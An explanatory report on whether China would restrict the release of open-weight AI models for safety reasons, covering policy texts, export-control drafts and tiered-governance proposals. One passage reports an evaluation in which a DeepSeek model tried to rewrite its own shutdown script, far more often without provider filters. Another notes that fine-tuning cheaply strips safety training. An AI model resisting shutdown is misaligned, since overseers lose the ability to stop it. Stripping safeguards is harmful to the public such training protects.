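# Would Beijing restrict the release of open-weight AI models for safety reasons?

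## Open weights and the ways a government can restrict them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so that anyone may download, alter and run it. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai release most of their strongest models this way, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs on their own servers. The Chinese government encourages open release, but it also wants AI to stay under control, and developers give up most of their control over a model when they publish it. President Xi Jinping expressed both aims in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, calling for efforts to "encourage open source and openness" and to ensure security and controllability. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has embraced open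 models but has not yet decided how to balance them against security.

### What a developer publishes

A model's weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model predicts its training text well. They determine how the finished model responds to any input. Producing them is the expensive part of building a model, and the program that runs them is short by comparison.

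The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech. According to The Wire China, within a day it became the first Chinese model to top a well-known coding leaderboard, displacing Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, and TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026) puts the free download at 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

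For the eleven days between K3's launch and the release of its weights for download, people could use the model only through an application programming interface (API). With API access, users send requests over the internet to the provider's computers, which run the model and return its answers. The provider can log and filter this traffic, cut off an abusive customer, or patch the model overnight. Once users have the weights, they can run the model on their own machines, where the provider can do none of these things.

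Open weights are also less than full open source, which would include the training data and training code. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes a gradient from models only the developer can use to models anyone can download, and notes that full openness is uncommon. For the four Chinese model families it profiles (Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5), it lists open weights, architecture and code, but no training data. Moonshot went somewhat further with K3, also publishing a technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure, according to ifeng's *Kimi K3正式开源* (2026). Outsiders still cannot rebuild such a model from scratch. This hardly matters for misuse, since the weights alone are enough to run a model and retrain it for another purpose. Chinese officials and companies use one term, *kaiyuan* (开源, "open source"), for both open-weight and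 fully open-source releases.

Open weights usually come with a licence. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which permits almost anything. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 also requires attribution in products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Such terms restrain people who worry about being sued, but others can ignore them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta, whose licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models. Chinese users allegedly used them for military purposes anyway.

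### Why nobody can recall a release

Moonshot could delete K3 from its own pages, and Hugging Face, the public repository that hosts the file, could remove it too. But neither could delete the copies on other people's machines, and anyone who has a copy can post it again. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that there is no central record of who runs an open model, because users can run it on any sufficiently powerful hardware.

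Anyone who has a copy of the weights can also alter the model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a user can reverse much of that training by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort as minimal. They also cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it to a harmless task, and standard tests often failed to detect the damage.

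Providers also run filters that screen a model's requests and answers, but these stay on the provider's servers and are not part of the released weights. DeepSeek acknowledges this in its release policy and therefore tests without the filters every model it plans to publish, according to 刘 (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. In an evaluation by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of cases with the provider's filters on and in 40% with them off, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). This is a single test of one behaviour, but the 40% figure is the one that applies to somebody who downloads the weights and runs them without filters.

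Hardware limits how widely an open-weight model can be used. Webster notes that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of equipment to run at full capacity, so a file the size of K3 is easy to store but hard to use. The cost excludes most individuals, but not a company, a foreign state or a well-funded criminal group, and equipment tends to get cheaper while the file stays in circulation.

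This means a government can act only before publication. The Chinese ministries seem to accept this. The draft export controls they published in October 2026 exclude technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, according to the Ministry of Commerce's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). For the same reason, a new restriction can prevent only the marginal risk, which is the harm that one more release would make possible beyond what existing models and tools already allow.

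### Forms a restriction could take

A general ban would forbid Chinese developers from publishing any weights, including those of small models that run on a phone. Most possible measures are much narrower, and someone who predicts that Beijing "will close open source" may mean any of them.

Pre-release review would require developers to submit each model for testing and wait for approval. How restrictive this is depends almost entirely on how hard the tests are to pass and how quickly the reviewers work. Easy tests would add little more than paperwork, but if no strong model could pass, the requirement would amount to a ban on releasing strong models.

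A licence works in a similar way but is based on trade law. China keeps an export catalogue of technologies that companies may not send abroad (prohibited) or may send abroad only with a licence (restricted). Officials can make the licence almost a formality. For open-source releases, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) proposes an automatic licence. Its spokesperson described this as granted more or less on filing, according to 谢 and 黄 (2026) of the state news agency Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. Even so, requiring companies to apply gives officials an opportunity to refuse. Catherine Thorbecke made this point about the October draft in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), arguing that Beijing is not shutting off the flow of models but is making clear that it can.

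Officials could also withhold only the most capable models. Under this approach, usually called tiered governance, developers release ordinary models freely, stronger ones go through review first, and the most sensitive stay closed. Özcan and colleagues recommend such a scheme to all governments, with each release depending on demonstrated safety. Webster reports a suggestion by Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations that a major incident could lead Beijing to stop the most advanced open releases while still allowing others. This would affect models at or near the frontier, the highest capability that exists at the time.

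A domestic-only rule is hard to reconcile with open weights, because people abroad can download any file on a public website. In practice, such a rule would end public downloads and let developers give the weights to approved users inside China. The October draft contains a similar rule. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported that the draft prohibits exporting the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data.

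Finally, officials could simply tell a company not to publish. Webster has no doubt that the government can stop a release "through legal or other means", and there are precedents for the other means. Meinhardt and colleagues mention reports of travel restrictions on some DeepSeek executives and recall the campaign against China's technology platforms that began in late 2020. Unpublished guidance would be very hard to detect from outside, because observers would see only a model that stayed behind an API and perhaps a company statement about commercial strategy. The absence of a published rule is therefore fairly weak evidence that companies are free to publish what they like.

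### Safety, security and *anquan*

A restriction is "for safety reasons" if officials impose it mainly to prevent harm that the model itself could do, either because people misuse it or because it acts outside human control. The risk areas in DeepSeek's policy are a reasonable guide to which harms count. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) lists them as cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The victims could be in China or elsewhere. If Beijing withheld a model because criminals might use it to attack Chinese power stations, the reason would be both safety and national security. A restriction does not count if its main purpose is to keep know-how from American competitors, gain leverage in a trade dispute, protect a company's revenue or suppress unwelcome political speech.

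Chinese official language does not distinguish "safety" from "security". The word *anquan* (安全) covers both, so translators have to pick one. TC260's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), a technical document from the national committee for cybersecurity standards, uses "security" in its own English title. A national standard on the same subject followed, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University translated it in CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*. The translated title uses both words, beginning with "Cybersecurity" and later saying "Basic Safety Requirements", although the Chinese has *anquan* in both places.

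The ambiguity goes beyond translation. When MOFCOM's spokesperson explained the AI part of the October draft, the first reason was to keep the technology *anquan* and controllable. 谢 and 黄 reported that this reason covered attacks on critical infrastructure, defence and government systems; the danger of such tools reaching non-state actors; harm to the common security of humanity; and the need to keep AI under human control at all times. An American official would probably treat the attacks as a national security issue and human control as an AI safety issue, and perhaps assign them to different departments. Because the Chinese justification combines them, readers cannot tell from its wording which motive is at work. What a rule covers and exempts is better evidence. A safety motive is more likely if the rule stops dangerous models from reaching anyone than if it stops only foreigners from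 getting valuable technology.

### Who in Beijing could act

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content and services, led the drafting of the country's main rules on generative AI, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Six other bodies also signed them, including the science ministry, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. The measures do not settle when a company may publish a model, because of how Article 2 defines their scope.

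Article 2 applies the Measures to the use of generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies and institutes that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. When the rules came out, the law firm Han Kun (2023) also read the article as excluding research and internal use. Article 22 counts an API as a service. No article mentions publishing weights.

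When Moonshot offers a Kimi chatbot to people in China, it is a provider under the Measures. If the service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing of the algorithm with the authorities. When Moonshot uploads the weights of K3 to a repository, it is not providing that service. A Chinese company that downloads K3 and builds a public chatbot on it becomes a provider with its own duties. Özcan and colleagues write that the Measures apply to open and closed models alike, which is true of services built on the models but not of publishing the weights. The heaviest administrative penalty the Measures themselves add, in Article 21, is suspension of the service, which would not affect copies already in circulation.

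The Cyberspace Administration still has informal influence over what DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot do elsewhere, because all three run public services in China and need its goodwill for them.

MOFCOM has the more direct legal route. It revises the export catalogue with the Ministry of Science and Technology, under the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on the import and export of technology. These controls apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country, regardless of the audience for a service. The spokesperson's offer of an automatic licence for open-source release implies that the ministry regards such a release as an export. Article 16 of the Measures makes the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology one of several departments that supervise generative AI services, but gives it no particular power over weights. The Party leadership has authority over all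 of these bodies and could decide the matter without waiting for any of them to write a rule.

### The main events so far

- **20 January 2025:** DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model whose ability and low cost surprised investors around the world.
- **July 2026:** Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on the 16th and published its weights on the 27th.
- **16 October 2026:** MOFCOM and the science ministry proposed export controls that would cover the weights of the largest models, and invited comments until 15 November.
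- **3 December 2026:** DeepSeek published a policy that sets safety conditions for releasing the weights of its most capable models.

In early December 2026 China had no general ban on open weights. DeepSeek reaffirmed in the same policy that it was committed to open release, and a day later TechNode reported that Alibaba had released another open-weight model, Qwen4-35B-A3B.

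## The view that openness is settled national strategy

Many observers expect the releases to continue because they think Beijing has already settled on openness. They argue that officials have endorsed open release for nine years and that it meets industrial needs that will last as long as China is short of advanced chips. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation, call Beijing's support a calculated strategy, although they also expect officials to start reviewing the strongest models. If these observers are right, officials would have to give up something they value a good deal to stop a release for safety reasons.

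### Nine years of endorsements

In July 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, published the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which covers the period up to 2030. The last of its four basic principles is "Open-Source and Open". Under this principle, the State Council promised to "advocate the concept of open-source sharing", to have companies and universities innovate together, and to pass research results between military and civilian users. This meant sharing research in general, since nobody yet had a large language model to publish. The State Council also promised to ensure the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI", so openness and safety have both been official aims since 2017.

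In its 2021 five-year plan, the Chinese government made it a priority to encourage institutions to publish their code, arguing that this speeds up technological development, according to *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* in The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI).

Xi took the idea abroad in October 2023 with his Global AI Governance Initiative, which set out how China thinks the world should manage AI. He criticised unnamed countries for "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes that the Initiative also had a single line encouraging open-source AI. He regards that line as the model for what Xi said on the subject in 2026.

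The most detailed endorsement came in August 2025, in the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), a plan to spread AI through the whole economy. One of its supporting measures is to "promote a thriving open-source ecosystem". The State Council explicitly included models, asking for the "openness of models, tools, and datasets". It also encouraged universities to count open-source work towards students' credits and to recognise it as a faculty achievement. In the part on global cooperation, it called AI an "international public good" and promised to push for the technology to be "open-source and accessible".

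The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, is much terser. One sentence calls for 推进开源体系建设 ("advancing the construction of the open-source system") and for better mechanisms to run it, without mentioning model weights. A nearby passage on regulation calls for graded management of how people apply new technologies, and for a system to manage AI risks over the whole life of a product. The government was less reserved in its review of 2025, which listed Chinese large models' lead in the world's open-source ecosystem among the year's achievements.

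These texts are good evidence of a stable preference for openness, since successive plans repeat it and none discourages open release. They are much weaker as promises, because their operative verbs are "advocate", "support", "encourage" and "promote", and no document gives a company the right to publish a model regardless of its capabilities.

### Why a country short of chips would publish its models

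The industrial argument starts from China's shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China has only 5% of the computing power of the United States, which puts it two years behind. Cheung and Wang take this from an account posted on GitHub, so the figure is second-hand. They also cite an estimate that America's four biggest technology companies together invested $350 billion or more in AI in 2025, compared with under $40 billion for the comparable Chinese companies combined.

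Webster notes that limited access to chips makes it hard for Chinese start-ups to both train their next models and run their current ones for customers. If a start-up publishes its weights, other companies can run the model on their own hardware, including American chips that a Chinese company may not be able to buy. The start-up can then keep more of its own chips for training.

Outside developers also adapt the model to new tasks, find faults in it and write software that runs it more cheaply. The original developer can use what they learn in the next version. *Two Loops* (2026), from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements that attract more users. The commission concludes that this lets China innovate "close to the frontier despite significant compute constraints".

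Chinese companies learn from each other in the same way. Meinhardt and colleagues recall that many built their first language models on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Later, many adopted a design called mixture of experts, which needs less computing because it uses only part of the model for each piece of text. DeepSeek published a particularly effective version in the winter of 2024–25. When chips are scarce, it helps if companies don't have to repeat their rivals' expensive experiments.

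But people who adapt a finished model do not supply the computing power to train the next one. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said in January 2026 that the gap with American models might not have narrowed at all, in performance or in computing. Kimi K3 has since made his remark about performance look dated, but not his remark about computing. Developers can also publish their methods while withholding the weights, so some of the benefit of openness would survive a restriction. Openness probably helps China get more out of the chips it has without making up for its shortage of them.

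Publishing weights may also help China make better chips. Nvidia's strength lies partly in CUDA, the software platform most AI developers use to program its chips. A rival such as Huawei has to offer software that runs the same models just as well, and its engineers can tune that software much more precisely if they have the weights. Liang reportedly said that Chinese products are "rapidly dismantling" Nvidia's CUDA advantage, but that it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's and Chinese factories cannot make enough of them. The State Council's 2025 plan supports work on both AI chips and their software, so open models fit an industrial goal Beijing already has.

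The argument from technological sovereignty is that open weights let Chinese institutions use AI without depending on a provider that can cut off access. A Chinese ministry that used an American model through an API would send its data abroad and could lose the service at any time. In mid-2026, Anthropic cut off international access to Fable 5, and Z.ai released a large open model the next day, according to The Strategist. A closed Chinese model would keep the data in the country, but its provider could still end the service. If the ministry has the weights, it can run the model on computers with no outside connection and retrain it on classified files. Cheung and Wang argue that government, banks and the military can get this independence only by possessing the weights.

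Chinese officials have acted on this logic. By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies had built localised versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems, according to a report that Meinhardt and colleagues cite. State media reported that local data offices and technical partners were adapting the models and sharing their experience with DeepSeek. At a May 2026 roundtable hosted by a court under the Supreme People's Court, the scholar Gu Lingyun called open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty" and also worried about losing track of altered copies.

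Cheung and Wang add that open release is hard for Washington to stop. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have required licences for the weights of advanced closed models worldwide, but the rule did not cover published weights. The government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. Chinese legal scholars noticed that American law did little to restrict Chinese models posted on public websites. This advantage may not last, because by July 2026 people in Washington were discussing bans on open models by country of origin.

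Not all of these arguments require weights that anybody can download. Huawei could tune its software on a copy it received under contract, and a ministry or a bank could run a private copy offline. Public release is the cheapest way to reach thousands of such users, and it spares them from negotiating with the developer. Beijing could still end public downloads and, with some effort, keep most of the benefits for domestic chips and sovereignty. It would lose the work of foreign developers, the use of foreign hardware, and the influence that comes from supplying models to other countries. The case for worldwide release is therefore narrower than the case for open weights inside China, and it rests mainly on China's shortage of computing power and on foreign policy.

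### What Xi said in Shanghai

People who think the question is settled usually cite Xi's speech of 17 July 2026. Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) reported it as a vow to challenge American dominance by releasing open-source models. The official text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), is milder. In the first of four observations, on openness and growth, Xi urged countries to seize a historic opportunity to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (鼓励开源开放、合作共享). He then moved on to industrial upgrading and did not return to open source.

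Some evidence still supports the stronger reading. Xi was attending the conference in person for the first time, and he spoke the day after Moonshot launched K3. He described China as a provider of "international public goods relating to AI". He also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which Sheehan reads as a criticism of the United States. If Beijing now withheld models on security grounds, foreign governments could cite that phrase against it. Ten days after the speech, Moonshot published K3's weights, apparently with no objection from the authorities.

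Sheehan accepts that the line clearly endorses open source but thinks it only restates existing policy. Open models are China's best selling point abroad, and Xi addressed much of the speech to foreign governments, so Sheehan expected him to say more about them if Beijing were fully committed. He also warns against counting every mention of "openness" as a reference to open source, since Chinese leaders often use the word about trade and investment. Still, according to The Strategist, he thinks open source has too many political advantages for the Party to drop it.

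ASPI's article goes further and denies that Xi endorsed open models specifically. He used a four-character slogan, 开源开放 ("open source and openness"), which dates from the 2017 plan. Before ChatGPT, state media applied it to cloud computing and data sets, and as late as March 2026 Xinhua used it for the design of AI chips. The Strategist concludes that the slogan is vague enough for Beijing to stop releasing open models without contradicting it.

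Webster also traces the phrase to 2017 but thinks that it now refers to open weights as part of something broader. This reading seems the most plausible. By July 2026 weights were the best-known thing that Chinese AI companies gave away, and the State Council had named models in its 2025 plan, so an audience in Shanghai would almost certainly have recognized the reference. But ASPI is right that the phrase commits Beijing to little. If officials withheld the three or four strongest models and let companies publish hundreds of others, they could still truthfully say that China encourages open source.

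In his second observation, on risk, Xi called for AI to be "secure and controllable" and always under human control, and for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to prevent misuse. Webster connects this with Xi's 2014 formula that "development is the foundation of security, and security is a precondition of development". Under the 2023 generative AI rules, the state is likewise to give development and security equal emphasis. An official who followed the formula would not treat the line on open source as permission to ignore danger.

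However, the language of control is as old and flexible as the language of openness. In the 2010s, Sheehan explains, "controllable" meant roughly that the Chinese state should have sovereign control over the technology. Explicit concern about humanity losing control of AI appeared in the early 2020s, and officials now also apply "controllable" to industrial systems. The promise to keep AI under human control appeared in a set of ethical norms in 2021 and again in the 2023 Initiative. China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mainly with harmful content rather than loss of control. It would be a mistake to dismiss the open-source line as a stock phrase but read "secure and controllable" as a warning of future restrictions.

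The end of the speech was less routine. Xi quoted an old saying, "A man of wisdom adapts to changes", and asked governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" as AI advances. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. Sheehan takes the saying as a hint that the policy could change if the technology does, though he admits he may be over-reading it. Nine days earlier, Xi had told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", which Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) took as an escalation in tone.

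None of this shows that Xi connects loss of control with published weights. Arcesati finds it unclear whether Chinese leaders share AI safety researchers' worry that a system might pursue goals its makers never intended. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a contributor to the same forum, thinks Beijing is not ready to abandon open source, but expects more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Three months later, the Ministry of Commerce proposed its export controls, with a simplified licence for open-source release. The proposal fits her forecast better than it fits either an unconditional commitment to openness or a ban.

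### How far the policy binds anyone

Companies, rather than the state, started most of the wave of open models. Meinhardt and colleagues find that DeepSeek succeeded with little or no direct state support. Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a high-level symposium only after the company's V3 model had attracted wide attention. Government help for open models has mostly meant training engineers, building computing centres and creating favourable conditions, though some local governments now pay for open-source work more directly. Beijing adopted a practice that was already succeeding, and it could drop the practice if the drawbacks grew. Meinhardt and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that continued support was "by no means guaranteed".

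The policy also does not require companies to publish their models. The chair's statement from the high-level meeting in Shanghai called an open-source ecosystem an important path to inclusive AI, but it also asked governments to respect companies' "independent choices" on matters such as intellectual property. ByteDance keeps its flagship image and video models closed. In May 2025, Tang Jie argued in the Party newspaper *People's Daily* that the industry needs open and closed models as "two legs", one to develop the ecosystem and the other to safeguard national security. The Strategist takes these as signs that Beijing will tolerate both open and closed models.

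Alibaba's behaviour is the closest thing to a test of whether Xi's words influence companies. It had not released the weights of Qwen 3.7, but on 19 July, two days after Xi's speech, it said that Qwen 3.8 would be open. The Strategist says Xi's call for openness is the likely reason. The timing suggests political influence but doesn't prove it, because Alibaba had also found a way to earn money from open weights. Webster points out that, with Qwen 3.8, it followed Moonshot in seeking a share of the revenue of outside companies that run its models.

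Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) says that Chinese lab leaders at the conference reported no government pressure to close their models, but suggests that the consensus for open weights is less durable than they believe. Reuters had already given some reason for doubt on 7 July, when it reported that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. The two accounts are compatible, since officials can raise an idea without pressing it, and executives may not tell foreign visitors everything.

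The releases Beijing has allowed are better evidence of its position than its statements are. Webster infers from the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the risk of any of them unacceptable. A senior engineer at Z.ai gave Cheung and Wang a possible reason. Few people have the computing power to run such large models at a scale that would threaten China, and the United States, the one country that clearly does, already has stronger models. That reasoning would not apply to a Chinese model more capable than any American one.

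## The view that only the most capable weights will be withheld

Advocates of tiered governance would leave most Chinese models open and withhold only the few strongest. Beijing could then stop the release of a model more capable than any American one and still support open source. Cheung and Wang expect the government to settle on something like this. *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) describes a similar combination in July 2026, when Xi offered the world China's open models while Beijing tightened control over its most advanced technology.

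### A proposal in three tiers

The fullest version of the idea comes from a May 2026 roundtable held by the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court. Gu Lingyun of Peking University warned there that neither developers nor regulators can recall published weights or trace altered copies, so officials would have to sort models before publication.

Cheung and Wang report a proposal by Chen Bing of Nankai University for sorting open-source technology. Developers of basic and general-purpose technology would only have to file with the regulator. Developers of "strategic and frontier" technology would have to pass a security assessment, and the government would apply substantive export controls. In principle, developers would not open-source core technology that bears on national security, or would do so only in a limited way within a strictly controlled scope.

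Chinese AI companies already know the filing procedure from their public chatbots, so the lowest tier would change little for most of their published models. The frontier tier is more demanding because it combines a security assessment of whether a model is dangerous with an export-control check on whether it may leave the country, and a model could pass one and fail the other. "Limited" opening of core technology presumably means giving the weights to approved institutions, which is close to the domestic-only rule that some people expect for the strongest models.

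Cheung and Wang report no test for distinguishing frontier technology from core technology, and most of the arguments would probably be about that distinction. Kimi K3 topped a leading coding leaderboard, so it would surely have counted as at least frontier technology. Moonshot would then have needed an approval that the law did not require in July 2026.

### Dangerous models and valuable models

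Huang Li, another Chinese scholar, proposes a narrower rule in a 2026 article. The government would draw up a negative list of models that developers may not publish. A model would go on the list if somebody could use its published weights to learn how to synthesise the components of biological or chemical weapons, or to find vulnerabilities in computer systems.

Chen's tiers depend partly on how important a technology is to the state, while Huang's list depends on the harm a model could do. Suppose a company trained a model that was exceptionally good at designing chips but no help to a terrorist or a hacker. The company could publish it under Huang's list, but under Chen's tiers officials could call it core technology and keep it in China. If Beijing adopted Chen's tiers and then blocked a release, outsiders could not be sure safety was the reason. A refusal under a list like Huang's would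 be much better evidence of a safety motive.

As written, though, Huang's criteria are too broad. They might prohibit the release of any good coding model, because programmers routinely use AI models to look for faults in their code, and some of those faults are vulnerabilities. Officials would have to decide how difficult a vulnerability a model must find, and with how much human help, to be put on the list. They would face the same problem with weapons, because a model that repeats a chemistry textbook helps far less than one that can correct a failed synthesis. So a negative list would need tests and thresholds too.

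Cheung and Wang name three more experts who have argued for tiered regulation: Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led the group that drafted a Model Law on Artificial Intelligence; Zhang Linghan, director of the Institute of AI Law at China University of Political Science and Law; and Zhang Huibin, a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law. At least some of them strongly support open weights and see tiers as a way to keep open release going. In *From Open-Source Code to Open Weights* (2026), Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei defend open weights on the familiar grounds of scarce computing power and domestic chips. They want the state to turn open weights into infrastructure that benefits everyone, while keeping the technology under Chinese control.

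The expert drafts of a national AI law also favor openness and would give open-source developers lighter duties than others. That makes sense for a small developer who gives a model away, earns little from it and cannot supervise its users, but less sense for the strongest models, where the lack of supervision is the problem. Lawmakers could limit the lighter duties to models below the frontier, but a blanket exemption for open source would also cover the models that a tiered system is meant to restrict.

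These drafts have no official standing. Zhou's group wrote the Model Law as independent research, without a request from the national legislature or the State Council, and its full title includes "expert draft for suggestions". Experts were still producing drafts in October 2026, when Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covered a new batch.

### Open models in the official risk frameworks

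Official bodies have been more cautious than the scholars about proposing limits. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) identify the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, issued the framework with the national computer emergency response centre, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. Alibaba, one of the main publishers of open weights, was among the contributing companies.

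TC260 warned that developers who build on a widely used open model can pass its defects on to their own products, and that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". The committee proposed stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from open models to others. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying, and they seem right. Such an assessment may help with inherited defects, but it would not stop a criminal who alters a model on purpose.

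The framework's other measures would not all work equally well for open weights. To prevent help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, TC260 recommended leaving sensitive material out of the training data. Downloaded copies would keep this protection, although a determined user could still try to teach the model the missing material. For loss of control, the committee suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations. A provider could install these on its own servers, but they would not affect copies on other people's servers.

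The framework also grades AI risk, but the grades were designed for applications, and officials would have to change them considerably to decide which weights to withhold. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists five levels, from low risk to "extremely serious risk". The grade depends on how people apply the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Testers can examine only its intelligence before a developer publishes the weights, because nobody knows in advance who will download a model or what they will do with it. TC260 also wants the regulators of individual sectors to adapt the grades to their own fields, but a general-purpose model does not belong to any one sector.

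The framework is not binding, but TC260 has a record of turning such guidance into standards quickly. It published the first version in September 2024 and, four months later, a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. Standards on labelling AI-generated content had taken effect by October 2025. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading risks. A tier for open models could enter Chinese regulation this way without a new law.

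A year later TC260 replaced the document with its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The new preface sounds more worried, citing automated cyberattacks and the possibility of self-improving AI developing beyond human prediction and control. It still calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务). According to a state television interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the new version also sets red lines for downloading and using open-source models. Those red lines restrict users in China and would not stop an attacker abroad who downloads the same file.

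In the interview, Wen Yuheng, who works at the law institute that Zhang Linghan directs, called the framework a yardstick that regulators can hold companies to, even though it is not compulsory. Wen also argued that safety requirements should be proportionate to the risk. Tiered governance is based on this principle, but Wen applied it to innovation in general and did not propose keeping any model closed.

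### How near the idea is to policy

By late July 2026, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account of the state broadcaster CCTV, had explained the logic of tiers to a mass audience. Cheung and Wang cite a version dated 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. State television is unlikely to promote an idea the leadership dislikes, so the commentary suggests that tiers are at least acceptable in official circles. It is much weaker evidence that anyone had decided to introduce them.

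Four days later, China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper, published *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026), an opinion article praising open weights for making AI accessible to all. The two pieces are compatible, since most models would stay open under a tiered scheme. But the Chinese public read about limits while foreigners read about benefits, so someone who follows only the English-language coverage could easily underestimate the interest in tiers.

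Cheung and Wang's evidence is weaker than the claim in their summary that Beijing is "converging" on tiered governance. In their conclusion, they describe the system as a discussion among legal scholars and in Party media, and acknowledge that it had not entered legislation by August 2026. They name no Chinese opponent of tiers, so it is hard to tell whether the scholars agree or the study only collected supporters. An intellectual property court, which does not regulate AI, hosted the roundtable. Huang's research received money from a major project of the National Social Science Fund, but a state grant does not make a scholar's conclusions official.

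The Ministry of Commerce's meetings with companies about limiting the most advanced models are better evidence, because the ministry has the power to act. But the meetings did not persuade Webster, who still considered the question undecided four days after Cheung and Wang's study appeared.

Companies' behaviour at the time fits Webster's conclusion better. On 13 August, the day the study was published, DeepSeek launched the official version of V4 Pro and Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, according to Lv (2026), in *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*. These were flagship models, which a frontier tier would be meant to cover. In October the ministry did propose export controls, as Chen had recommended, and limited them to the weights of the largest models. It also offered a simplified licence for open-source release, and Concordia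 AI headlined its analysis "not the end of open weight". So far, the government has proposed something like a tiered scheme, but one much less strict than Chen recommended.

Shen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post on 8 July that some analysts outside China thought tighter rules might be imminent because Chinese open-weight models were catching up with the best closed ones. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had recently become the first Chinese language model to rank among the top three on leading benchmarks. Mark Witzke, a scholar of technology policy at the University of California San Diego, compared the situation with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. He told the newspaper that as open models approach the same cyber and biological risks, China "may make the same calculation as the US" and find them too dangerous to release, especially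 in open form.

One weakness of the comparison is that, according to Shen, Anthropic itself restricted Mythos to a select group of American organisations. A company that normally keeps its weights can start with a few trusted customers and widen access later, but publishing the weights gives everyone access at once. Chinese officials would therefore face a starker choice than Anthropic did, which could make them either more careful or more reluctant to intervene. Moonshot's release of K3 less than three weeks later does not refute Witzke, whose forecast was about models as dangerous as Mythos. The Wire China was similarly tentative that month, suggesting that limits "may now be necessary".

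### Whether officials could make tiers work

A tiered scheme depends on tests that can distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. Özcan and colleagues, who favour such a scheme, acknowledge that there is no common standard for when a developer may publish an advanced model, so one company can release a model that another would consider too dangerous. They also warn that without systematic evaluation, people may discover only after a model's release that it has crossed a dangerous threshold.

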